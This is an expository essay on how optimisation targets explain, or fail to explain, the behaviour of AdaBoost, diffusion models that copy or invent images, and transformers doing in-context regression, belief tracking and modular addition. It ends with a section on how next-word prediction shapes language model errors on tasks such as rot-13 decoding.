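*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) explains AdaBoost's success without relying on the loss. It compares AdaBoost with random forests, which grow large trees on random samples of the training data, consider a random selection of inputs at each split, and take a majority vote. Random forests do not minimise any loss from one tree to the next, but their accuracy is similar to AdaBoost's. Both methods usually interpolate, meaning they fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

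Suppose 100 trees all fit one mislabelled training example. Each tree gives the wrong label to a small region around the example, but the regions have different shapes. A new case nearby might fall inside 30 of them, so the trees vote 70 to 30 for the correct label. Together, the trees predict the wrong label only at the training example and very close to it. More trees make the vote more stable, and larger trees make the regions smaller. Wyner and colleagues therefore recommend large trees and many rounds, with no early stopping.

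Mease and Wyner's most extreme test fits this account well. They trained AdaBoost on 5,000 examples with labels unrelated to the inputs, 20 per cent of them +1 and the rest −1. Each tree had 256 groups, and the final classifier fitted every training label. Its error on new data still fell from 21.2 per cent after the first round to 20.0 per cent, the lowest possible. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits every training label, but it would assign +1 to about 20 per cent of new cases, whereas AdaBoost assigned it to almost none.

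Interpolation doesn't always work so well. In another of the replies, Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov placed examples with two inputs on five concentric circles. AdaBoost's error began to rise after tens of rounds, and by 800 rounds it was only slightly lower than a nearest-neighbour classifier's. Oddly, adding eight irrelevant inputs reduced the error to the level achieved by early stopping. Averaging might explain this, since trees with more inputs to split on can differ more from one another, but Bickel and Ritov did not test that.

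Freund and Schapire prefer to explain AdaBoost by its margins. An example's margin is the weighted share of trees that vote for its correct label minus the share that vote against it. Larger margins on the training set give a better guarantee about errors on new data, and AdaBoost tends to increase them. But Leo Breiman's arc-gv algorithm, which maximises the smallest margin, had a higher error than AdaBoost. Defenders of the theory answer that the whole distribution of margins matters. They may be right, but nobody has yet turned this idea into a target that predicts AdaBoost's accuracy. Wyner and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call a conjecture.

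### Why the ideal denoiser copies

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise to images at many levels, from barely visible to overwhelming, and the network tries to recover the originals. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves towards the network's estimate of the clean image while lowering the noise level.

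The loss is squared error, so the target is the conditional mean, the average of the originals that could have produced the noisy input. On a finite training set, the only possible originals are the training images *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. At noise level σ, the target is

*D*(*x*) = the sum over training images of *w*ᵢ(*x*) *y*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ(*x*) is proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *y*ᵢ‖²/2σ²). These weights are the posterior probabilities of the training images, given the noisy input.

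Researchers often describe the same target using the score, which is the slope of the log density of noisy images. That density consists of one Gaussian bump around each training image, and differentiating its logarithm gives

score = (*D*(*x*) − *x*)/σ²

Training a network to match the score, which researchers call score matching, therefore has the same target as training it to remove noise.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, analyses the smallest useful case, with "images" that are single numbers and a training set of −1 and +1. The target then simplifies to

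*D*(*x*) = tanh(*x*/σ²)

At a noise level of 0.3, an input of 0.3 is 0.7 away from +1 and 1.3 away from −1. This makes +1 about 790 times as probable as −1, and the target output is tanh(0.3/0.09), or about 0.997. For the same input, the target output falls to 0.29 at a noise level of 1 and 0.07 at a noise level of 2, because with more noise either training point could plausibly have produced 0.3.

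Generation from 0.3 then goes almost straight to +1. While the output stays at about 1, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to the noise level, from 0.7 to 0.35 at a noise level of 0.15 and to 0.07 at 0.03. Every positive starting point ends at +1, and every negative one at −1.

Real images make the weights even more lopsided. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If one training image is closer to the input than another by an average squared difference of only 0.01 per number, then at a noise level of 1 the closer image is about 4.7 million times as probable. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trace copying to these lopsided weights. One training image dominates the weighted average, and the generated image collapses onto it.

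Diffusion models sometimes copy training images, but they also generate a wide variety of new ones. They can generate new images only because they miss the empirical optimum, so it is worth asking how they miss it.

Smoothing partly explains why a network can produce something new. Chen found that small networks with a penalty on large weights learned a version of the score with a gentler slope between the two training points. If the gentler section runs from −0.7 to 0.7 at a noise level of 0.3, an input of 0.3 ends at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, a new point between the two training points. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that networks smooth the weights, so that several nearby training images influence the result. But there are many ways to smooth a function of 3,072 numbers, and they would lead to different images, so smoothing alone doesn't determine what the network will produce.

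### The best denoiser that sees only patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) predicts which image a convolutional network will generate from a given starting noise. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. They tend to be local, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it, and translationally equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

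Kamb and Ganguli then derived the constrained optimum, the best denoiser with both properties. For each pixel, it works as follows:

1. Take the patch of the noisy image around the pixel.
2. Compare it with every patch of that size in the training images, wherever the patch lies.
3. Weight each training patch by its posterior probability, using the same formula as before but only for the numbers inside the patch.
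4. Output the weighted average of the central pixels of the training patches.

When a denoiser is both local and equivariant, distant parts of the image it generates can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. With equivariance alone, it could only generate shifted copies of whole training images. Locality alone would let it mix training images, but every patch would have to stay in its original position.

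Kamb and Ganguli give the example of a training set with one black image and one white image, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser would generate only those two images, but the constrained optimum can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. It can therefore generate an image with a black half and a white half, but not a single white pixel on a black background, because eight of the nine pixels in that pixel's patch are black.

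Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving it the same starting noise as trained networks and comparing the resulting images. They used four sets of small images, showing digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. In their summary, they report a median r² (the share of pixel variation that the theory accounts for) of about 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching type of network on each set. Some of their detailed results are slightly lower, including a median of 0.90 for everyday objects.

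The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. A region turning into a trouser leg therefore isn't affected by anything outside its patch, including how many other legs the image already has.

The theory's predictions are less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. On 100 images from such a network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. Most modern image generators use attention or similar mechanisms, so the theory explains them only partially at best.

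### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size in the trained networks instead of deriving it, and found that it shrinks as the noise falls. The patch size is a single curve over time, so it could hardly account for the agreement on thousands of individual images. But because it was measured and not derived, the locality itself remains unexplained.

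Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the statistics of the images rather than from the convolutional design. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Take two pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and find the linear formula that best estimates the first from noisy versions of both. With a noise variance of 1, the formula gives the first pixel a weight of 0.37 and the second a weight of 0.28. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the correlation is only 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the second pixel gets a weight of just 0.025 even at the higher noise level. The best formula for correlated pixels therefore relies mainly on nearby pixels, and relies on them less as the noise falls, even though nothing in the calculation restricts which pixels it may use.

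Some of Kamb and Ganguli's own findings favour the data as the explanation. One of their two types of network, the U-Net, can use information from the entire image, yet it too relied on small patches late in generation. On faces, the local theory without equivariance described the U-Net best. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that this is because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the training images, which is a property of the data. The design clearly matters too, because their other type of network, the ResNet, has patches of at most 17 by 17 pixels and followed the equivariant theory on the same faces. A more direct test would be to retrain one network on images with the same content but weaker correlations between neighbouring pixels. If the data are responsible, the patches should change even though the design has not.

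### Memorisation takes time

Another explanation is that networks would copy if they trained for long enough. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained U-Nets with attention and about half a billion weights on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small images. At first the loss fell on both training images and unseen ones. Then the two losses diverged, and the networks began to generate copies. A generated image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1 per cent with the largest training set to 100 per cent with the smaller ones.

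The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. If copying began after 20,000 steps with 2,048 images, it should begin after about 160,000 steps with 16,384 images and almost 10 million with a million images. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in a text-generating model and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that they trained further on a small set of images. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same result.

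Favero and colleagues explain the pattern using kernel regression, whose learning speed they can calculate. At low noise, the ideal score has a sharp feature around each training image. The time kernel regression needs to learn the broad shape of the data doesn't depend on the number of images, but the time it needs to learn the sharp features grows at least in proportion to that number, roughly because each image makes up a smaller share of the training data.

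Early stopping can prevent copying. When the losses separated, the network trained on 16,384 images generated no copies, and its images also scored best on a standard measure of quality. With AdaBoost, by contrast, stopping early often did harm.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Before memorisation, the networks generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise. Afterwards, each network's faces moved towards its own training set. The two empirical optima have no training image in common, so they can't explain the earlier agreement. Favero and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that both networks were approaching the population optimum. But the networks also had the same design, so a shared inductive bias could have contributed.

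Even a network that generates no copies may have moved partway towards the empirical optimum. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that well-trained models remove noise more accurately from training images than from unseen ones. The gap grew with training time and model size, and was widest at intermediate noise levels. One reason for this peak is that individual training images make much difference to the target only at those levels. At high noise the target is close to the average of all the training images, whatever the input, and at low noise the input is already almost clean.

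### What networks learn before they copy

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that early stopping and the linear growth in memorisation time largely explain why large diffusion models don't copy. They consider it more urgent to find out what the models learn before they memorise. A model that generates pure noise never copies either, so a theory also has to explain fidelity, or how closely the generated images resemble the true distribution.

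They trained U-Nets on up to 16,384 small images, varying the number of images, the network size and the training settings. The training time before memorisation again grew in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks memorised sooner but achieved better fidelity before they did so. Smaller training sets made fidelity worse, even though they also raise the ratio of network size to data, so fidelity doesn't depend on that ratio alone. Smaller batches, meaning fewer images per training step, and larger learning rates also improved fidelity before memorisation. Existing theory relates both settings to the final solution, so it doesn't directly explain a benefit that appears earlier in training.

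Before running the experiment, Marion and Wu wrote down their prediction that the distance between generated and real images would fall until memorisation began and then rise. Instead, it fell, rose and fell again. This happened whether they measured the distance against training images or unseen ones, which rules out ordinary overfitting. They checked whether the network was learning to handle different noise levels at different times, but found no clear pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, did not show the effect, and its cause is unknown.

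Marion and Wu also found that the usual measures of fidelity could not distinguish new images from copies. Training images and unseen images come from the same distribution, so a set of generated images that is close to one is close to the other. They list three open questions:

- What would measure novelty and fidelity together?
- How do the training settings shape a network before training has converged?
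- How does the structure of the data affect what the network learns?

Marion and Wu kept the network design fixed, so they did not test whether locality determines what networks learn before memorisation. Favero and colleagues' networks eventually copied, so whatever kept them from copying at first was temporary. Kamb and Ganguli's patch-based optimum may describe a stage of training in some networks and a permanent limit in others, such as the ResNet with its 17-pixel patches.

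### Signs of a wrong target

If a target explains a behaviour, systems that come closer to the target should show the behaviour more strongly. One can check this by comparing two points in a single training run, or two versions of an algorithm that reach different losses. Doubling the size of AdaBoost's steps raises its loss but leaves its accuracy about the same, so the explanation fails the check. It fails more clearly for diffusion models, which eventually produce copies of training images instead of new images if training continues.

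A second check, which requires no experiment, is to consider what other systems would reach the same optimum. If some of them behave quite differently, the target can't explain why this system behaves as it does. Anyone who had written down the exponential loss could have made Freund and Schapire's argument about multiplying *F*, which would have cast doubt on much of the advice. For diffusion models, by contrast, only one function minimises the loss, so the target makes a definite prediction, and the new images show that it is wrong.

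Another check is to look for the same behaviour in a system without that objective. Random forests also fit noisy labels and still predict well, which suggests that AdaBoost's resistance to noise doesn't depend on the exponential loss. This is weaker evidence, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

A failed prediction needs checking too. LogitBoost's numerical fault looked like a problem with its loss until Bennett tracked the loss during training. Bühlmann and Yu showed that some of the advice about stumps came from applying the target to the wrong quantity. In both cases, it would have been premature to abandon the target because of the first bad result.

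The right replacement for a wrong target depends on how the target failed. The empirical optimum for diffusion models left out limits on the network, and adding locality and equivariance produced a new target that predicts individual images. Even fully minimising AdaBoost's exponential loss does not determine the accuracy, so a better calculation of the minimum would not help. Wyner and colleagues instead gave a mechanistic explanation, based on how the trees divide up the inputs and combine their votes.

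## Connecting the target to the mechanism inside the model

A network can have thousands of activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, and a known target helps researchers decide what to look for among them. For the coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, the target depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so it is 0.68 after one head in one flip and also after 51 heads in 101 flips. Under the uniform prior, the targets for those two sequences are 0.67 and 0.50, so a network trained on coins drawn from that prior has to use both the number of heads and the number of flips. It needn't store either number in an obvious form, but it must compute something equivalent to match its target.

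The target also provides a standard for judging a proposed circuit. For example, the journey model with a camera should predict 46 minutes if there is a queue and 14 if there isn't. Suppose that two of its units, *a* and *b*, are both 1 when there is a queue and 0 otherwise, and that the output is 14 + 32*a*. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from activations, could read the queue perfectly from *b*. But if a researcher sets *b* to 1 on a day without a queue, the prediction stays at 14. Setting *a* to 1 raises it to 46, the target value when there is a queue. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the information in a unit, but intervening on the unit can test this.

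### One answer from two algorithms

A target usually doesn't determine which algorithm the model uses. Suppose a prompt contains one example, with input *x* and output *y*, and the model has to estimate the weight that turns inputs into outputs. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the noise has the same variance as the weights, the target is ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which gives *xy*/(*x*² + 1). A model might instead start from a weight of zero and take one gradient step on half the squared error. With a step size of 0.2, this gives 0.2*xy*.

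| Example | Ridge regression | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 2, *y* = 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| *x* = 3, *y* = 6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

If every test input were 2 or −2, the two methods would agree whatever the outputs were. Other inputs distinguish them, but a model whose outputs match ridge regression could still compute them in several ways. For the first example, gradient descent on the ridge objective with step size 0.1 gives 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and so on, approaching 1.6. In Marr's terms, these ways of computing the answer are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

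Examining a model's internals doesn't always settle which mechanism it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two teams analysed the same network and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a mechanistic explanation must make falsifiable predictions as well as trace causes.

### Which algorithm transformers run in context

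Two studies from 2022 examined how transformers solve regression problems given in a prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) first proved that a transformer could carry out either a gradient step or ridge regression, by constructing weights that do so. The ridge regression construction updates its solution one example at a time.

Such a proof doesn't show that training finds those weights, so they also trained transformers on problems with eight coefficients. With enough layers, the networks came close to the target. They matched least squares when the data had no noise, and ridge regression with the penalty that the target requires when it did. On the noiseless data, shallower networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was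 poor.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes on a network that solved problems with four coefficients, one to read out the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output, and another to read out the least-squares weights. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, as one would expect if the network computed the weights from the sum. Probes for the sum did much worse on a control network whose task always had the same weights, so the probes were not just doing the regression themselves. However, gradient descent and ridge regression both use this sum, so finding it can't show which one the network runs. Akyürek and colleagues also did not change either quantity inside the network to test whether its predictions changed accordingly.

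*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) obtained a closer match by simplifying the network. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match. Standard attention first applies softmax to the match scores, which makes them positive and add up to 1. The paper left out softmax, which gives linear attention.

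After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input *q* is

step size × average over the examples of *y* × (*x* · *q*)

Linear attention computes exactly this if the keys are the example inputs, the values are their outputs and the query is the new input. For the first example in the table and a new input of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 4.8, the same as multiplying 3 by the weight of 1.6.

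The trained one-layer network made almost the same predictions as a gradient step with the best step size. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the network's loss rose just as the gradient step's did. This shared failure helps distinguish a gradient step from ridge regression. The step size was tuned for smaller inputs, so a larger input makes the fixed step overshoot, while ridge regression gets closer to the true weight of 2, as the last row of the table shows.

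The one-layer network takes a gradient step because its architecture is limited. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) cites a later proof that a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible loss by implementing gradient descent. The gradient step is therefore optimal for this architecture, though it falls short of the unconstrained target.

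Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. A variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss, described the networks well. But for five layers they had to tune a step size and a correction for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The evidence that the network implements this particular algorithm is therefore weaker than for one layer.

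They also tested the more usual format, in which inputs and outputs are separate tokens. A two-layer network matched one gradient step, apparently by using the first layer to combine each input with its output. This may be why Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer networks, which had separate tokens, matched a gradient step so poorly.

Later work moved away from plain gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a version that uses different step sizes in different directions, which helps if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues that transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For *x* = 2 and *y* = 4, the slope at zero is −8 and the curvature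 is 4, so one second-order step reaches the least-squares weight of 2. This account is closer to that of von Oswald and colleagues than it sounds, since GD++ already corrects for curvature.

### Belief states

For some sources, the target requires a model to track more than the next token. A hidden Markov model produces tokens while moving between states that an observer cannot see. The observer's belief state is the posterior over those states, given the tokens so far.

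*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that cycles through 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer starts by giving each of the three phases a probability of one third. After the observer sees 0 then 1, the next token must be the random bit. After 1 then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probability that the next token is 0 is one half in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the phase differ. In the first case, the token after next is certainly 0, while in the second it is 1 with probability 0.75. An observer who remembered only the next-token probability would lose information needed to predict the token after next.

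When a source has three hidden states, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal because each new token applies one of three fixed updates to the current belief. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe to predict the correct belief state for each input from the transformer's 64 final activations. Plotting the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

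A probe with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce the fractal from any activations. One check was to pair the activations with the wrong belief states while keeping the same set of points. The probe fitted to these pairs mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. With the correct pairs, a probe fitted on a fifth of the data reproduced the pattern on the rest, and the fit improved as the model trained.

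The second source produces two random bits followed by a bit that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented them well, but a probe on all the layers together recovered them. The distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while the distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31 per cent. The network therefore distinguished between belief states even when the difference didn't affect its next prediction.

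The theory predicts only part of this result. A recurrent network has to carry all the information it will need in its current state, but a transformer can reread earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second problem perfectly without a linear representation, so the target doesn't require one. The linear pattern must therefore come partly from how training finds solutions.

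Two later papers extend the theory. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around the space of beliefs, which begins to connect the pattern to the operations that produce it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the geometry for a broader class of sources. It represents each context as a vector that determines the probabilities of all possible futures, so contexts with nearby vectors must lead to similar predictions.

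### Changing a belief

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs that their probe found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests this on the Mess3 network, because the correct output is known for every possible belief. A researcher can change the activations to represent a different belief and check whether the output changes to the right probabilities. The paper reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out directions along which changing the activations does not produce the right output. A near-perfect fit on unchanged activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction.

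*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) explains that the correct output also depends on timing. Suppose a hidden state produces heads with probability 0.9. The source stays in that state with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to a second state, which produces heads with probability 0.2. If an intervention puts the network in the first state for the current token, the correct output is 0.9 for that token and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the next. A researcher who compared the output with the wrong number could reject a correct circuit or accept an incorrect one.

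### Elimination and tracking in attention

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* studies how transformers reach two known posteriors. In the first task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output, and the prompt reveals the pairs one at a time. The target gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a probability of one quarter, so the entropy is 2 bits. To match the target, the network needs information about which outputs have appeared, but not about their order.

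The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states, and the network has to update its probabilities for the hidden state as that state changes. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model, which the prompt describes at the start. The entropy of the networks' predictions differed from the target's by an average of 0.003 bits in the first task and 0.000075 bits in the second. The researchers also compared the full distributions, because different predictions can have the same entropy.

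In the first task, the keys in the first layer were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, which makes it easier for attention to pick out one symbol without the others. In later layers, the queries matched mainly the keys of the remaining possibilities. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a curve ordered by the target's entropy, and the predictions improved most where few possibilities remained. The paper interprets these results as three stages, in which the network sets up the hypotheses, eliminates those the evidence rules out, and then refines its confidence.

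The interventions support parts of this account. Removing one attention head from the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold, but this is weak evidence for elimination in particular, because the same would probably happen with many other computations spread across six layers. The researchers also trained a version of the second network without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations, but at 50 observations it was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 bits for the full network. Late attention therefore matters for longer sequences, although this test doesn't show what information it carries. Nobody replaced one posterior with another inside the network and checked whether the output changed correctly.

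The same paper also shows that networks with the same target can reach similar predictions through different mechanisms. Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, had an error of 0.024 bits on the hidden Markov models, compared with 0.049 for a transformer of similar size. Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, matched both on the first task but had an error of 0.41 bits on the second. A network may thus fail where others succeed because its training didn't find suitable operations.

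A sequel, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), looks for the same patterns in language models. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, one direction accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in the value vectors on mathematical text, compared with 12 to 25 per cent on mixed text. The keys in Phi-2, another open model, were even closer to perpendicular. These similarities are only suggestive, since ordinary text has no known posterior to compare them with.

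### Likelihood ratios in context

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) gave two-layer transformers a simpler decision. The prompt contains labelled points from two sources, and the network has to decide which source produced a new point. If the sources are known, the best rule compares how probable the point is under each of them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best decision depends on the point only through the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities.

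In one task, the sources have different centres, and the ratio is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates plus a constant. In the other, they have the same centre but different spreads. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the wider source is

0.375*x*² − 0.69

for a point *x* on a line. Points beyond about 1.36 in either direction more probably come from the wider source. No weighted sum could express this rule, so a network that solves the task must compute something like a square.

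In the second task, the network was right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.0 per cent for a rule that knew the true spreads. Its outputs ranked points almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On the task with different centres, the network scored 78.3 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for a rule that knew the true centres. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the network learned an approximation, and its match with the ratio did get worse when they moved the centres further than in training. But the target doesn't know the true centres, so even it would score somewhat below 84.6 per cent.

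Chaudhry and Gadkari studied the mechanism with the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to its intermediate activations. These activations already partly reflected the ratio in the task with different centres, but hardly did so until the end in the task with different spreads. Some first-layer attention heads also wrote strongly in the direction of the final decision in the first task, but not in the second. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the heads contribute directly to the decision when a weighted sum is enough, and that the network otherwise uses its first layer to prepare quantities such as squares. They describe this evidence as correlational. A stronger test would be to change the supposed squared quantity and check whether the decision moves by the right amount.

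### When later layers depend on earlier ones

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) ran an intervention of this kind. They first derived what a transformer should do if its layers can gather only a limited number of measurements from the prompt. Each measurement is a weighted combination of the regression coefficients, plus noise. A one-layer network has to fix all its measurements in advance, while in a deeper one the next measurement can depend on the first result.

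Under a Gaussian prior, choosing measurements based on earlier results has no advantage over fixing them in advance. For example, if a coefficient has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the variance after the measurement is 0.2 whatever the result. The result therefore doesn't affect which measurement is best next, and the best plan is to measure the most variable combinations from the start.

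Raj and Reddy constructed a second prior in which the result does matter. The coefficients sit at the branching points of a tree, and only those along one path from the root are nonzero. The sign of each coefficient on the path shows which branch to follow. A tree with eight levels has 255 coefficients, but only eight are nonzero, so a network can follow the path with eight measurements. A network that chooses its measurements in advance can measure combinations of all the coefficients on a level. But at the fifth level it has to combine 16 coefficients, only one of which is nonzero, and this makes the signal four times weaker relative to the noise.

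Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of network with the same total number of measurements. One had many layers with one measurement each. The other two had a single layer, one with feedforward blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) and one without. Under the Gaussian prior, all three had about the same loss. Under the tree prior, the deep network did best, and the one-layer network with feedforward blocks closely matched the best advance plan they could find. The deep network still did worse than the simple path-following strategy, so it had not reached its own optimum.

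To test whether the deep network chose its measurements along the way, Raj and Reddy recorded the keys it used for one prompt and inserted them while it processed another. In this network, the keys determine what each layer measures. The loss rose sharply when the two prompts' correct paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It rose little when the paths were close or the replacement began in a late layer. One would expect this pattern if earlier results guide later measurements, but not if the intervention alone caused the damage. Raj and Reddy repeated the experiment on a more conventional linear-attention transformer to check that the result didn't depend on their special design.

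### Why networks add with waves

In these studies, the target says what a network should compute and researchers then look for the mechanism. For modular addition, an optimum can also explain why the mechanism has its particular form. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so that with seven numbers, 5 + 4 gives 2. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task often learn Fourier features, which are weights that rise and fall in a cosine wave across the numbers. For numbers *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the waves allow the network to compute

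cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where *p* is the number of hours on the clock and *k* is the frequency of the wave. The result is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other when *p* is prime. On a clock with 71 numbers, the closest wrong answer scores 0.996, so a single frequency barely separates them. Averaged over all 35 frequencies, the correct answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores about −0.014.

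Other weights can also solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training tends to produce waves. It defines a network's margin as the smallest gap, over all the examples, between the output for the correct answer and the highest output for a wrong one. Since larger weights can increase this gap, the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. If training uses log loss with a penalty on weight size, the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks.

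They then found the weights that maximise the margin for a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit squares the sum of its two inputs. A unit has three sets of weights, one for each number and one for the answer. Its contribution to the average margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets. The squares of all the strengths must add up to a fixed total, say 1. If the unit uses one frequency, each strength is 1/√3, and their product is 0.192. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√6, and the two products add up to 0.136. A unit therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency. The full proof also shows that, in a wide enough network, every frequency must appear in at least one unit.

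This target can select a mechanism because its objective includes the weights. Two networks with identical outputs have the same log loss, but the one with larger weights has a larger penalty. Morwani and colleagues give an example of weights that solve the task without such waves but have a smaller margin.

In experiments with 71 numbers, the networks approached the predicted margin, and almost all the strength of each unit's weights was in one frequency. The proof requires squared activations and a particular way of measuring the size of the weights. With a more common activation function and an ordinary penalty, about 90 per cent of the strength was typically in one frequency, so the prediction held approximately outside the conditions of the proof.

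The maximum margin describes where training should end, but not the order in which the waves appear. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses that order in a similar network. It represents numbers using a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and predicts that the network will learn Fourier features one at a time, with a plateau before each. If training stopped on one of these plateaus, the network would have only some of the waves, and the maximum margin alone would not explain which were missing.

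## Explaining the errors of language models by what they are trained to predict

A language model's training objective can explain some of its errors, even though nobody can calculate the probabilities the model should give to the next word of ordinary text. Researchers look for a factor that matters for predicting text but should be irrelevant to the user's task. They then vary that factor while keeping the task equally hard, and check whether the errors change with it.

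McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system built to predict Internet text would be more accurate when the task, the correct output and the input were all common in such text. Their "teleological approach" adapts Anderson's rational analysis by replacing a mind's goals, environment and limits with the training task, training data and network architecture.

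### Likely and unlikely answers

Their main example is a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common that sentence is in ordinary English. Bayes' rule shows why it might:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a message decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and that "Well, if they don't come, so be it", which differs by one letter, is 1,000 times as common. A model that knew the cipher perfectly would rule out "come", however common it was. But if the model's knowledge of the cipher is slightly imprecise, the coded message might be only 100 times as probable under "code" as under "come". The model should then judge the sentence with "come" ten times as probable as the one with "code". McCoy and colleagues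 claim only that the network's problem has this form, not that the network carries out this calculation.

They tested the prediction with 100 sentences from a news site. In a second set, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and in a third they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy on other tasks with a single correct answer followed the same pattern.

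| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Moving each "a", "an" or "the" back one word | 83% | 2% |
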